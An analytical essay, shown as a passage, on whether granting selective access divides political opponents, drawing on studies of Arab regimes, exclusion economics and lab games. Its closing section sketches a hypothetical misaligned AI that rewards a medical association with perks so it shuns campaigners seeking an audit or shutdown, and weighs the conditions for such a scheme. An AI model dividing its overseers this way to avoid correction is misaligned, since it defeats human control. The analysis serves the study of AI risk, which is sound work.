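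Cabinet posts did not reliably keep parties from protesting. Parties outside the cabinet protested in 76 of 1,370 yearly observations (5.5 percent), and parties inside it protested in 11 of 277 (4 percent). The difference is in the expected direction, but Buckles could not distinguish it from zero.

Applied to Lust-Okar's theory, this means that many of a party's members may join a march even when the party officially stays away. She could reply that a license belongs to the whole party, whereas a cabinet post mainly rewards a few politicians. A member who marches with a banned group puts the party's legal status at risk, so its leaders have a reason to expel him, as A Just Russia did with the Gudkovs. The African figures also can't be used to test the effect of a license, because every party in them was already allowed into parliament.

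### Repression as the cause

Elizabeth Nugent argues that the way a ruler represses his opponents determines how polarized they become, meaning how much they dislike each other and disagree about policy. In Egypt, Mubarak's police concentrated on the Muslim Brotherhood, while in Tunisia, Ben Ali's repressed Islamists and secular opponents alike. Nugent concludes that Egypt's opponents became more polarized, while Tunisia's grew closer.

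Nugent explained how this happens in a 2021 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, *Polarization, Democratization, and the Arab Spring Podcast #39*. A repressed group learns whether others are treated the same way, and a group that feels singled out may become more defensive. Repression also affects whom the group's members meet in prison. Rached Ghannouchi, one of the leaders of Tunisia's Ennahda, was jailed alongside secular opponents. Ali Laarayedh, an Ennahda politician who later became prime minister, recalled that secular politicians visited him after his release in the mid-2000s. Islamists and secularists signed joint agreements in 2003 and 2005. When Nugent began her research in Tunisia, politicians from the two camps had each other's phone numbers. In Egypt, by contrast, she said that Brotherhood families did not marry into other families.

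The comparison is a problem for Lust-Okar's theory because both countries had a divided structure, yet relations between the opponents differed. A defender could answer that Tunisia's most comfortable licensed parties kept away from Ennahda. Nugent herself describes a loyal party there that had split from the ruling party and had several men on the state's payroll. The license may explain why those parties stayed away, and shared repression may explain why others came together.

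Reverse causation is a problem for Nugent too, since a ruler might single out one group because the others already dislike it. She answers that rulers mostly inherit their methods. The British had governed Egypt by co-opting some groups against others, and left behind a police force that could tell which groups were a threat. Tunisia inherited overlapping French agencies that gathered much intelligence but couldn't tell a dangerous group from a harmless one. If so, the pattern of repression predates the quarrels it is supposed to explain. But British and French rule differed in many other ways, and two countries are too few to show which difference mattered.

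### The experiment in Tunis

The psychological part of the argument has better evidence. *The Psychology of Repression and Polarization* (Nugent 2020) reports a laboratory experiment conducted in Tunis in May 2016 with 434 adults recruited outside the venue. Some participants received a prime, a short prompt meant to make them think about repression aimed at one group. Others received a prime about widespread repression.

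Nugent (2018) first reported the results in a working paper, *The Psychology of Repression and Polarization in Authoritarian Regimes*. The prime about targeted repression made people identify more strongly with their own group and widened the gaps between groups in their feelings about each other and their policy opinions. The prime about widespread repression weakened that identification, narrowed both gaps, and made people identify more with the other group. The primes seemed to change policy opinions by changing group identification.

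The experiment shows that thinking about who suffers repression can divide people or bring them together, even within half an hour, but it can't show that the same thing happened to Egypt's party leaders over thirty years. Nugent recruited ordinary citizens partly because Tunisia's politicians were busy with the transition, and argued that research finds smaller differences between politicians and the public than scholars assume. That may be true of how people reason, but unlike the participants, a leader deciding whether to join a march has a party to lose.

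In Egypt, too, it is hard to tell whether repression or the law divided the opposition. The chapter *Targeted and Widespread Repression in Authoritarian Regimes* (Nugent 2020) classifies opposition groups under Mubarak as co-opted, tolerated or targeted. The co-opted groups were largely the licensed parties, and the main target was the unlicensed Brotherhood. Lust-Okar would say that the ban gave the police a reason to go after the Brotherhood and spare the others.

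### What would tell the two accounts apart

On Lust-Okar's account, the groups stay apart because of what they would lose by protesting together, whatever they think of each other, but on Nugent's, their hostility would keep them apart even if they had nothing to lose.

| What happens | If licensed parties fear punishment | If targeted repression has polarized the groups |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty for joint protest disappears | Cooperation returns quickly | Distrust continues for years |
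| Leaders meet in private | They can be friendly | They rarely meet, and get on badly |
| The ruler represses everyone but leaves the licenses alone | Licensed parties stay away while joint protest costs them extra | The groups slowly grow closer |
| A court licenses one group and arrests continue as before | The group leaves its banned partners | Little changes |

Evidence from Egypt after Mubarak supports both explanations. In 2011 the Brotherhood formed an electoral alliance with the Wafd and Karama, as one would expect if punishment had kept them apart. Two years later secular parties appealed to the army, which looks more like a result of lasting distrust. But Lust-Okar's account allows for fear of what the Islamists would do in power, so the appeal isn't clear evidence against it.

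Egypt since 2013 comes close to the third row. Nugent told Democracy Paradox that the state arrested perhaps 60,000 Brotherhood members and sympathizers and then turned on journalists and other critics. On her theory, this should eventually draw opponents together, but it had not obviously done so by the time Morsi died in 2019. Harvard's Belfer Center described the arrests of activists whom the government accused of working with the Brotherhood. It judged the accusation false and such cooperation unlikely, and thought the real reason was that the activists had met to plan a joint opposition coalition for the next parliamentary election. Six years of repression may be too few to unite opponents, since Tunisia's had shared decades of it. Egypt also punishes contact with the Brotherhood so heavily that fear alone could keep everyone away.

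### Tests across many countries

Recent studies of many dictatorships do not test Lust-Okar's theory directly. They measure whether opposition parties exist, but a test would have to compare rulers who admit all their opponents with rulers who admit only some. *Parties of dissent* (Rivera Celestino 2025) analyzed all dictatorships between 1955 and 2008 and found that opposition parties made nonviolent mass protest more likely, whether or not they sat in an elected legislature. The paper's explanation is that parties help opponents communicate and coordinate. *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions* (Skigin and Pérez-Liñán 2025) found that allowing several parties lowers the risk of revolt from below but makes gradual democratization from above easier. The two findings may be compatible, because a party can organize a protest without wanting a revolt.

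*Divided opposition*, a study of elections and protests in electoral autocracies, suggests another cause. It argues that opposition parties with unequal money, organization and leadership come to distrust each other, and split under the pressure of an election or a protest. A license would add to this inequality by giving one side offices and a newspaper. In Egypt and Morocco, though, the excluded movement often had the larger following, so a researcher could check there whether the party that keeps its distance is the one with fewer resources or the one with a license.

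The 13-country dataset also allows a rough comparison. In 2010 Egypt, Libya, Syria and Tunisia relied on repression more than on formal recognition, and they saw much more turmoil the next year than the others. In Morocco and Jordan, where the state recognized more groups, opponents mostly asked for reform. Lust-Okar puts Morocco and Jordan in opposite classes, so the amount of repression fits these outcomes better than her distinction does. Yemen is an exception, because it had included all its main groups and they still called for the regime to fall.

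One could combine these scores with records of joint protests, but all 33 changes in a group's standing in the dataset came after the uprisings began. Much else was changing then too, so the effect of a group's standing would be hard to isolate.

### Using a court ruling as an experiment

A court ruling that licensed one group would be a better test if neither the group nor the ruler had expected it. Egypt might provide such a test, because before 2000 some parties that the licensing committee had rejected won their licenses on appeal in the administrative courts. If the courts had assigned cases to panels of judges at random, and some panels were more lenient than others, who got a license would have depended partly on chance.

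Suppose a court licenses one of two similar leftist groups and leaves the other waiting. Before the ruling, each group held 40 percent of its protests together with a banned Islamist movement. A year later, the share is 15 percent for the licensed group and 30 percent for the waiting group. The waiting group's 10-point drop reflects changes that affected both groups, so the license would account for the remaining 15 points of the licensed group's 25-point drop.

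The same ruling would test a second prediction. If Lust-Okar is right, parties that already had licenses should become more willing to march with the newly licensed party, because they would no longer be joining an excluded group. They would not have this reason if the license had only made the new party lazier or richer.

The researcher would also have to check that the police treated the group and its banned partners as before, since otherwise a change in repression could explain the result. This makes bans particularly hard to study, because arrests usually follow them. Jordan is a partial exception. Its courts ruled the Brotherhood dissolved in July 2020, but the state did little to enforce the ruling until April 2025. If leftist parties drew back from the Brotherhood soon after the ruling, the ruling itself would be the more likely cause, but if they did so only after April 2025, enforcement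 would be.

The pandemic limited protest in 2020, and the Brotherhood's license had been in doubt since 2015, so the ruling can't have surprised many people. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because party leaders may ignore a ruling they don't expect the state to enforce. A researcher would need to interview those leaders soon after the ruling, before later events changed their memory of what they had feared.

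## Can access alone, without force, divide opponents?

Access alone can divide opponents, but less effectively than punishment. It works best when whoever grants access can see who resists, and could still exclude the challengers even if their challenge succeeded. Every ruler discussed so far could also jail people, so their cases don't show the effect of access by itself. The evidence comes instead from economic theory, laboratory games and a dispute between a newspaper and a radio station.

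### The licensed party's choice without the police

Selective access is a benefit or status that someone gives to some opponents, withholds from others and can take back. Examples include a party license, a seat on an advisory committee or an early look at a decision.

Suppose that the ruler in the earlier worked example has no police. A joint protest still succeeds half the time, the reform is still worth 10 to the licensed party, and protesting still costs 1 in effort. The ruler can respond only by withdrawing the party's access, which is worth *A* to it. Whether the party joins depends on when it would lose that access:

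- If it loses access whatever happens, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 − *A* = 4 − *A*. It stays away when *A* is more than 4.
- If it loses access only when the protest fails, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 − 0.5 × *A* = 4 − 0.5*A*. It stays away only when *A* is more than 8.

The same benefit therefore deters opponents best when winning would not restore it. A party that helps overthrow a ruler can hope that the next government will license it, so it mainly risks its license if the revolt fails. But after a successful campaign for a smaller change, the giver still controls access. For example, a company might meet regularly with some of its critics and refuse to see the rest. If the invited critics join a campaign that forces the company to change a policy, it may never ask them back. Access should therefore be better at deterring people who want a concession from the giver than people who want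 to remove him.

The chance of success matters too, as the table shows.

| Chance that a joint protest succeeds | *A* needed if the party loses access whatever happens | *A* needed if it loses access only after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 2 | About 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 80 |

When a protest will probably fail, a small benefit is enough to keep a party from joining, and it hardly matters when the party would lose that benefit. The threat of losing a benefit barely deters a party when the protest will probably succeed and the winners would get the benefit back. Access that had restrained a party for years could therefore quickly stop restraining it once people expected whoever granted the access to lose.

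A ruler with prisons can take away things he never gave, such as a politician's freedom, so he can make the penalty very high. Someone without force can take back only what he has given, so to deter a party that expects to gain 4 from a protest, he must first give it something worth more than 4.

The excluded group also behaves differently without the police. In the original example it lost 9 by protesting on its own, so it waited for the licensed party to march first. If it now loses only 1, the effort of protesting, then a 0.2 chance of winning something worth 10 gives it an expected net gain of 1, and it protests alone. The licensed party's silence can make that protest smaller but can't prevent it.

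This may give the licensed party another reason to stay at home. If the excluded group wants the same reform, the party can keep its access and still have a 0.2 chance of getting the reform. That chance is worth 2, so joining has to be worth more than 2 instead of more than 0. For the party to stay at home, *A* then needs to exceed only 2 if joining would end its access whatever happens, or 4 if joining would end its access only after a failure.

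### Buying a few to defeat the many

A giver only has to win over enough opponents that the rest are too few to block his plan. Suppose eight out of ten opponents must act together to block it. If he wins over three, only seven are left and the plan goes ahead. In general, if *k* out of *n* opponents must act together, he has to win over *n* − *k* + 1.

Suppose also that each opponent would lose 5 from the plan and the giver would gain 20. An opponent who knows that her refusal would block the plan won't accept less than 5.

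| Opponents who must act together to block the plan | Opponents the giver must win over | Cost at 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |

Although the plan does a total of 50 in harm to the ten opponents, the giver has enough to win over three of them, but not six or all ten. Resistance is therefore easiest to break when it needs nearly everyone, because the giver has to win over only a few.

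The price can fall much further. If an opponent expects three others to accept, she will lose 5 whether or not she refuses, so she might as well take whatever the giver offers. If all ten reason this way, they all accept almost nothing for a plan they all oppose. But if each expects the others to refuse, she refuses too, and the plan fails. Either outcome can last, because everyone's expectation turns out to be right.

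Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley used this reasoning in *Naked Exclusion* (1991) to explain how a monopoly could persuade its customers to sign agreements not to buy from a rival. In their example, a rival needs 15 of the 100 customers to produce efficiently, so the monopoly can keep it out by signing up 86. Chicago School economists had argued that this would never be profitable, because monopoly prices cost customers more than they earn the monopoly, so customers would demand more compensation than it could afford. Rasmusen and colleagues replied that a customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because no rival will appear whatever she does.

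They also showed what can happen when the monopoly approaches customers publicly, one at a time. Suppose it would earn 10 from each of 100 customers, each customer would lose 14, and it needs 90 signatures. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn.

Now suppose the monopoly has already signed up 70 customers and needs 20 more. It would pay 280 for those 20 signatures, because it would then earn 300 from the 30 customers who are left. The next ten customers can work out that the monopoly will get its signatures even if they refuse, so they sign for nothing, and so do the customers after them. The first 70 signatures would have cost at most 980, which the monopoly could also afford. Once the early customers realize that, they have no reason to hold out either.

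Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined this analysis in 2000, partly by distinguishing sellers who must offer everyone the same terms from sellers who can vary them. A giver who can make unequal offers doesn't need his opponents to be pessimistic. In the example with ten opponents, he can pay three of them slightly more than 5 each and offer the other seven nothing.

Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to rulers in 1997. In his model, a ruler takes wealth from one group of citizens and shares some of it with another. The two groups could stop him by resisting together, but the favored group gains by doing nothing. Weingast argued that the groups could still protect each other if they expected to face the ruler repeatedly and if each would stop helping a group that had failed to resist.

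A ruler may not have to pay the favored group. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which the ruler threatens to take tax revenue from any group that opposes him and give it to the groups that support him. Every group believes the threat, so none opposes him and he keeps the money. Collecting taxes requires force, but a company or charity could similarly threaten to move its funding from one group to a rival.

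*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) classifies ways to stop people from cooperating, including bribes, penalties and sabotage of their communications. A giver without force can still pay bribes and may be able to keep his opponents from conferring. Rasmusen and colleagues suggest that a monopoly could make sudden offers that expire before customers can talk. They thought exclusion unlikely if customers could communicate easily, and later experiments tested whether talking helps.

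### What players did in the laboratory

In Landeo and Spier's experiment *Naked Exclusion* (2009), named after the 1991 paper, participants played the seller and the buyers. Some sellers had to make every buyer the same offer, while others could vary their offers. In some versions, the buyers could talk before deciding, but nothing they said was binding.

The working paper, also called *Naked Exclusion*, compares the game with equal offers to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who expects the others not to cooperate should not cooperate either. Talking made exclusion less likely in this version, and sellers responded with more generous offers. When buyers could talk but sellers could make them unequal offers, sellers tried to divide them, and exclusion was more likely than with equal offers.

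The timing of the offers also matters. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) found that sellers who approached buyers one at a time shut out the rival significantly more often than sellers who approached them all at once.

Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned Weingast's model into a laboratory game. A leader faces two other players and can take from both, one or neither. Taking from a player costs that player 6, but half is destroyed, leaving 3 for the leader. If the leader takes from only one player, the other receives 1 of the 3. The attempt fails only if both players pay to challenge it. Cason and Mui avoided political language and regrouped the players at random every round, so a leader had little chance to punish anyone for an earlier challenge.

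The favored player gains from the leader's plan and would have to pay to oppose it, so a selfish player would do nothing, whatever the two players had told each other. Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that leaders left both players alone only 7 percent of the time when the players could not talk. This rose to between 25 and 37 percent when the players could talk, depending on whether they did so before or after the leader's decision. Some favored players were evidently willing to give up money to stop the leader from taking from someone else. But leaders who could read the messages used them to choose whom to target.

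Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, combined results from 144 of the earlier participants with new sessions of 378 more. In many of the new sessions, the same three people played together for several rounds. Leaders quickly learned to divide the players. The two players jointly defeated 69 percent of early attempts to take from both of them, and after the first ten rounds, 95.5 percent of attempts targeted only one player.

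Repeated play helped the players less than Weingast had hoped, because it also let the leader retaliate. Some groups stayed together for eight rounds, and the leader took from someone in at least six of those rounds. In nine of these groups, the favored player challenged the leader alone in the first round, and in eight of the nine, the leader targeted that player next.

Cason and Mui then changed the players' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had challenged before. Favored players challenged 30.2 percent of the time in the later rounds, compared with 12.8 percent when the leader could identify them. Successful joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

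Private messages also helped the two players defeat the leader, but mainly if the favored player promised to resist. When she did not, they succeeded at most 4 percent of the time. When both promised, they succeeded 48 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the version of the game.

These games are only partly free of force. Nobody could go to prison, but a leader could take 6 from a player who had received a favor worth only 1. Someone who controlled only access could not do that. The version with random regrouping is closer to access alone, because a favored player who challenged risked little beyond the favor and the cost of challenging. Leaders in that version still took from someone in 92.5 percent of the later rounds when the players could not talk, and in 75.3 percent when they could.

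Division was also easier because the leader's plan did the favored player no harm, whereas the plan in the earlier example would hurt all ten opponents. The participants were students playing for modest sums, with no followers to answer to and no history of working together. Real opponents might find it easier to trust each other than these students did, or much harder.

### Taking the benefit and resisting anyway

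Unlike a customer who signs an exclusive contract, an opponent who accepts access has usually made no promise that a court would enforce, so she can take the benefit and still resist. Only benefits she has yet to receive can restrain her. If the giver gives her everything at the start, *A* is zero from then on, and she is as free to resist as she was before.

The giver also has to find out that she has resisted. If he notices only half the time, her expected loss is half of *A*, so in the example where the party loses access whatever happens, *A* would have to exceed 8 instead of 4. Hiding the players' identities had a similar effect in the laboratory. Access should restrain people less when they can help the excluded secretly, by voting for them or leaking information to them, than when they have to march with them in public.

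The giver may also break his promise. Gehlbach and colleagues explain that people in a dictatorship can't rely on independent courts to hold a ruler to his commitments. They describe another model, by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which members of a ruling group can expel others if they have more power than those they expel. Suppose three members have power of 3, 4 and 5. The two weaker members could expel the strongest, since 3 and 4 make 7. But the weakest should refuse to help, because the member with 4 could then expel the member with 3. Similarly, an opponent who helps a giver defeat everyone else could have nobody left to protect her when he no longer needs her.

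Recipients can also share what they receive, as Egypt's Wafd party did in 1984 when it put the Muslim Brotherhood's candidates on its list.

The excluded can also make counteroffers. In the earlier example, the giver paid three opponents 5 each to let through a plan that would cost the other seven 35 between them. The seven could offer the three 7 each to refuse, or 21 in total. The giver can't match this, because the plan is worth only 20 to him. Even after paying, the seven would be 14 better off than if the plan had gone ahead. But they would have to agree on who pays, and trust the three to refuse the giver after taking the money.

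### Access that strengthens its recipient

Access can also make an opposition more dangerous to the ruler who grants it. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, models a ruler who can share power to prevent a revolt. Sharing power guarantees the opposition a minimum income but also raises its chance of winning a later revolt.

Both sides might prefer a deal in which the opposition promised not to use all of its new strength, but the ruler can't rely on such a promise. So he may refuse to share power, even if this sets off a revolt, because he would rather fight while his opponents are weaker.

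In Paine's example, a 1979 agreement in Chad divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defense ministry among three warring parties. The new defense minister used his troops to attack the government, and he won in 1982. Across Africa, members of ethnic groups with positions in the central government attempt coups and succeed more often than members of groups without them. Rulers often respond by keeping the defense ministry for themselves or their own party.

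Without armed force, the added strength would have to come from something else, such as information, contacts or public standing. Suppose these raise the chance that a joint protest succeeds from 0.5 to 0.7, and the party keeps them after losing its access. As the earlier table shows, *A* must then exceed 6 instead of 4 to keep the party out of the protest, or 20 instead of 8 if the party would lose access only after a failure. A benefit can therefore be worth more to the party and still do less to deter it from protesting.

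Strengthening an opponent can also help keep the peace. In an extension of the model, power sharing can make it harder for the ruler to go back on a deal, because the opposition can better defend what it has received. The opposition may then accept a deal it would otherwise distrust, but the ruler becomes less able to threaten to withdraw what he has given.

Some benefits carry less risk for the giver. Paine notes that opposition members of a legislature are further from the center of power than senior cabinet ministers. Higher wages or subsidies can delay a revolt without changing who would win it, and housing or public jobs can make people more dependent on the state. A cautious giver would therefore choose benefits that his opponents value but can't easily use against him.

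### A newspaper and its advertisers

A giver also needs to control something that people can't easily get elsewhere. In a later paper also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1998) checked their theory against well-known US Supreme Court cases and found that several did not fit. Standard Oil, for example, required its franchised gas stations to buy all their gasoline from it, but it sold less than a quarter of the gasoline in the western states, and more than 75 competitors remained in the market.

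The *Lorain Journal* case fits better. The *Journal* had a local monopoly on newspaper advertising when a radio station, WEOL, began to compete with it in the late 1940s. The paper told businesses that it would print their advertisements only if they did not advertise on WEOL. It could do this without force or payment because it already controlled advertising space that local businesses wanted.

The *Journal* was in a good position to divide the station from its customers. It could listen to WEOL to find out which businesses had defied it. Even if WEOL survived, the paper would still decide whose advertisements to print, so the station's customers would not necessarily regain access to the paper. And a business that expected the others to obey might have seen little point in supporting a station it thought would soon close.

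Rasmusen and colleagues nevertheless gave reasons to doubt that the theory fully explains the case. WEOL was already on the air, and if it had invested heavily and would not soon leave, businesses would have wanted compensation for giving it up. Business owners in a small town might also have met at church or in clubs and agreed to resist, although having at least 54 advertisers would have made agreement harder.

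The legal scholar John Lopatka and the economist Andrew Kleit argued that the boycott cost WEOL only about 15 percent of its revenue and would not have closed it. They put the station's return on equity at 2 and 11 percent in the two years the boycott lasted. Rasmusen and colleagues thought it unclear whether the station could survive in the long term on those returns. The revenue figure doesn't show how many businesses obeyed the paper, since WEOL could have replaced some of the advertisers it lost.

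The boycott ended because the federal government sued the *Journal*, not because the businesses resisted together. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled that the paper's conduct was illegal.

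## Could a misaligned AI divide its opponents by granting selective access?

A misaligned AI could divide its opponents by granting selective access only if it controlled something they badly wanted and could not get elsewhere. Several other conditions would also have to hold, including that the AI decides who gets access, which today is mostly up to developers. Neither of the two papers that come closest to modeling the idea reports an AI trying it. The nearest real case, from 2026, involved a company and one of its critics.

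### A scenario

Suppose hospitals, newspapers, charities and government offices rely on one misaligned AI system for much of their daily work, and people could still stop it by retraining it or shutting it down. Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that we can reason about such a system without making claims about its inner life. The system only has to act as if it pursued goals, and those goals must be able to differ from the ones its developers intended.

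The division could then happen in five steps:

1. Some organizations come to suspect that something is wrong. A medical association wants an independent audit, and a group of campaigners wants the system shut down.
2. The AI gives the medical association faster service, early notice of changes and a seat on a panel that advises on how the system should behave. It gives the campaigners nothing.
3. The AI lets the association know that these benefits will end if it signs joint statements with the campaigners or passes on what it learns.
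4. The campaigners ask the association to join them in calling for the system to be suspended during an audit. Doctors who would have agreed a year earlier now consider what they would lose.
5. The association publishes some mild criticism of its own. The campaigners go ahead without it and are too few to succeed.

The association is like a licensed party, and the campaigners are like an excluded group. The doctors still want their audit and may even like the campaigners. As in Lust-Okar's account, they stay away because of what they would lose by joining.

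### What a state can do that an AI cannot

An AI can't outlaw anyone. The campaigners keep their offices and bank account, and they can still publish. They can also sue in the courts and lobby legislatures, and both have powers over the AI and its developer that the AI does not have over them. Morocco's Justice and Charity has no such authority above the king to appeal to.

The campaigners should also frighten potential allies less than a banned movement would. Lust argued that a ban makes a group's strength and intentions hard to judge because the group has to hide. Campaigners whom an AI refuses to serve can still hold open meetings, where the doctors can listen to them.

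An AI's main advantage over a ruler is the number of offers it can make. Hassan II bargained with a handful of party leaders, but an AI that already deals with thousands of organizations could make each one a different private offer at once, based on that organization's needs. The laboratory games on exclusive contracts suggest that unequal offers divide people better than equal ones.

Private offers have a drawback, however. In the theory of exclusive contracts, later customers sign without being paid because they can see how many others have already signed. An organization that doesn't know what the others have accepted has less reason to think that resistance is hopeless.

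Secrecy is also hard to maintain on this scale. If the AI makes 10,000 private offers and each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making its offer public, the chance that none of them does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A single disclosure might alert the developer and lead the other recipients to compare their offers.

### Who decides who gets access?

The scenario assumes that the AI itself decides how to treat each organization. Today, AI companies choose their customers, set prices and limits on use, and decide which outsiders may see internal data. If an AI company used these powers to divide its critics, that would be a familiar kind of corporate conduct, and the AI would only be the product the company offered or withheld.

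Mohseni makes a similar point about AI that remains a tool. The people who control it become the other party in the bargain, and everyone else's welfare depends on how much those people care about them. That could be just as bad for the excluded, but the remedies differ because people can sue, regulate or boycott a company.

An AI could gain some control over access without anyone deciding to give it much. A company might let it answer support requests, assign scarce computing capacity, or choose which users to invite to test a new feature. Each task involves favoring some users over others, and a developer who reviewed only the averages might not notice that the favored users had something in common. The AI could also do better work for some users than for others, even if the company treated them all alike.

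The developer can reverse any of this once it finds out, and unhappy customers will complain to the developer. So this condition is probably the weakest of the six today. It would become more plausible as companies let AI systems manage more of their business without close review.

### Can the AI tell who has broken the terms?

A benefit restrains people only if they expect to lose it for breaking its terms. An AI that drafts an association's letters and summarizes its meetings could learn of a planned joint campaign before the public did. It would know much more than the *Lorain Journal*, which had to listen to the radio to find out which businesses had defied it.

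The AI would still not see everything. The doctors could meet the campaigners in person or plan with other software, and the AI could not easily trace the source of a leaked document that many people had received. It could, however, see joint action meant to influence the public, such as a signed statement. This condition therefore seems fairly easy to meet for open cooperation and much harder to meet for quiet help.

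Punishing a breach would also expose the AI. If the association's service got worse the week after it signed a statement, the doctors would probably notice, and so would other organizations if the same thing happened to several signers.

### Would anyone believe its promises?

The association has to believe that its benefits will continue if it stays away from the campaigners and end if it doesn't. The belief that they will continue is harder to justify if the AI is becoming more powerful. Mohseni applies an argument from the study of war that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The weaker party may therefore prefer to act while it still can.

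Mohseni illustrates this with a two-period game. In the first period, humans and an AI reach an agreement. Humans can then preserve the agreement by stopping the AI from becoming more capable and independent, or they can let it continue and accept whatever bargain they can get later. When the AI gave no weight to human welfare, in 65 percent of the later situations that Mohseni computed, humans stopped it even though both sides could have done better by continuing on fair terms, because the AI could not commit itself to those terms.

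The same doubt should make selective access less effective. Suppose access is worth 1 unit a month to the association. If the doctors expect it to last two years, they stand to lose 24 units by joining the campaigners, but only 3 if they think the AI will stop needing them in three months.

A contract might make the promises more credible. In 2026, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that humans and AIs could trade repeatedly. Mohseni replies that such rights support trade only as long as the AI gains more from trading than from breaking its word. In the scenario, a contract would also have to put the condition about the campaigners in writing, which the AI would presumably want to avoid.

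But the association doesn't need to trust the AI for long. It gets faster service every day, and it may put off joining the campaigners month after month.

### Do the opponents need one another?

Dividing opponents is pointless if one of them can succeed alone. If the developer can shut the system down and wants to, it doesn't matter whether the doctors and the campaigners cooperate. Dividing them helps the AI when the developer is unwilling to act or doesn't see the problem, and only broad pressure would get it to act.

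Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modeled the value of unity in a conflict of this kind. A "pro-human movement" that wants AI to assist workers rather than replace them opposes AI companies and their backers. The model's adversary is therefore a group of people, not an AI.

Each side divides its total strength equally among its parts. The sides fight a series of battles, each between one part from each side, and the chance of winning a battle depends on how strong the two parts are. The winner takes ground equal to one part, and a side loses the conflict when it has no ground left. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical adversary that has two parts and twice the movement's total strength.

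| Parts in the movement | Its chance of winning each battle | Its chance of winning the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% |

Park and Tegmark proved that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong adversary, but it is not always best against a weak one. If the adversary had a tenth of the movement's strength, the movement would win 95 percent of the time if united and 99 percent if split in two, because it could survive the defeat of one part.

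The members of the movement then vote on whether to unite more closely, which requires every member to agree. Each member has to give something up now to unite, but unity raises the chance of a later victory. In the example, going from two parts to one raises that chance by about 13 percentage points. If victory is worth 60 to a member, this increase is worth 8 to her, and she votes to unite if she would give up less than that.

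Park and Tegmark use this calculation to define five weaknesses that can lead a member to vote against unity:

- Myopic members care little about the future, so a later victory is worth less to them.
- Naive members underestimate how much the adversary's victory would hurt them.
- Collaborationist members believe they would gain from the adversary's victory.
- Defeatist members think the adversary is so strong that uniting would make no difference.
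- Complacent members think the adversary is so weak that the movement will win anyway.

Selective access is not on this list, but it adds to the cost of uniting in the same calculation. Suppose uniting would cost the member 4 in time and money. She votes for it, because 4 is less than 8. If the adversary then gives her access worth 5, which she would lose by uniting with the others, her cost rises to 9 and she vetoes the alliance, even if she is farsighted and correct about the danger.

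The model's unanimity rule makes dividing opponents look easier than it would be. Under that rule, the adversary can block an alliance by winning over a single member. In practice, the others could usually form an alliance without that member.

The evidence in the paper is thin. Some of it is quotations from leading AI figures that could encourage the five weaknesses, and Park and Tegmark acknowledge that these don't prove any intent to divide. They also describe two corporate campaigns. Packaging companies founded Keep America Beautiful, which told the public to clean up litter, and the plastics industry created the Council for Solid Waste Solutions, which promoted recycling. In their view, both campaigns split environmentalists who wanted to deal with the waste from those who wanted companies to produce less of it.

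Park and Tegmark's other historical examples are three military campaigns, including Operation Compass in North Africa, in which 36,000 British troops routed an Italian army of 150,000 whose positions were too far apart to support one another. These campaigns show that divided forces can lose to a smaller opponent. But they were chosen as cases in which division worked, and no winner rewarded some opponents for keeping away from the rest.

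### Groups that the AI depends on

Some opponents matter more than others because the AI needs something from them, such as chips, electricity or labor. In Mohseni's model of what such groups can demand, an AI that cares nothing for humans gives up resources only to keep its own production going. If it would lose 40 percent of its output without human help, it will give humans at most 40 percent of the resources. If humans need a third of the resources to live as well as they did before AI, a bargain can satisfy both sides. If the AI would lose only 20 percent, no such bargain exists unless humans can also threaten it with serious losses.

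Groups that supply the same thing can lose their leverage over an AI. Suppose an AI would pay up to 10 for chips, two companies can each supply all it needs, and each company would have 3 without a deal. If one company asks for 8, the other can win the contract by asking for 7, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is 3. Mohseni proved that identical suppliers all end up with what they would have had without an agreement, no matter how much the AI depends on them.

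In this case the AI divides the suppliers without threatening anyone or attaching any condition to the deal. Mohseni notes that the suppliers could avoid the outcome by controlling the input jointly. An AI that wanted to prevent joint control could offer one supplier a better deal for staying out. That offer would be selective access in the sense used here.

Mohseni also computed an example in which an elite of 5 percent of the population controls the computing that an AI depends on. The AI, the elite and everyone else make a single three-way bargain. Even if the AI gives human welfare no weight, the elite stays better off than it was before AI as long as the AI could produce no more than 92 percent of its output without human help. When the AI could produce half of its output alone, the rest of the population stays above its old standard of living only if the AI gives human welfare a weight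 of at least 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mohseni cautions that such weights depend on the units used to measure each side's gains.

An elite in that position would have little immediate reason to join the others in opposing the AI. But the example doesn't explain why the two groups would separate, because Mohseni assumed most of the difference between them. The elite had more bargaining power and would lose 20 percent of its former well-being in a conflict, while everyone else would lose 80 percent. When Mohseni gave the rest of the population the elite's bargaining power and 20 percent loss in a conflict, they too stayed above their old standard at the halfway point without any help from the AI's values.

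The elite also differs from a licensed party in the source of its advantages. A ruler can take back the privileges he granted to a licensed party, but Mohseni's elite is well off because it controls something the AI needs. It could use that control to protect everyone else, though whether it would is a question about people, not AI. It has a reason to act early, since it loses its position once the AI can manage almost entirely without it.

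### Could the opponents go to a rival?

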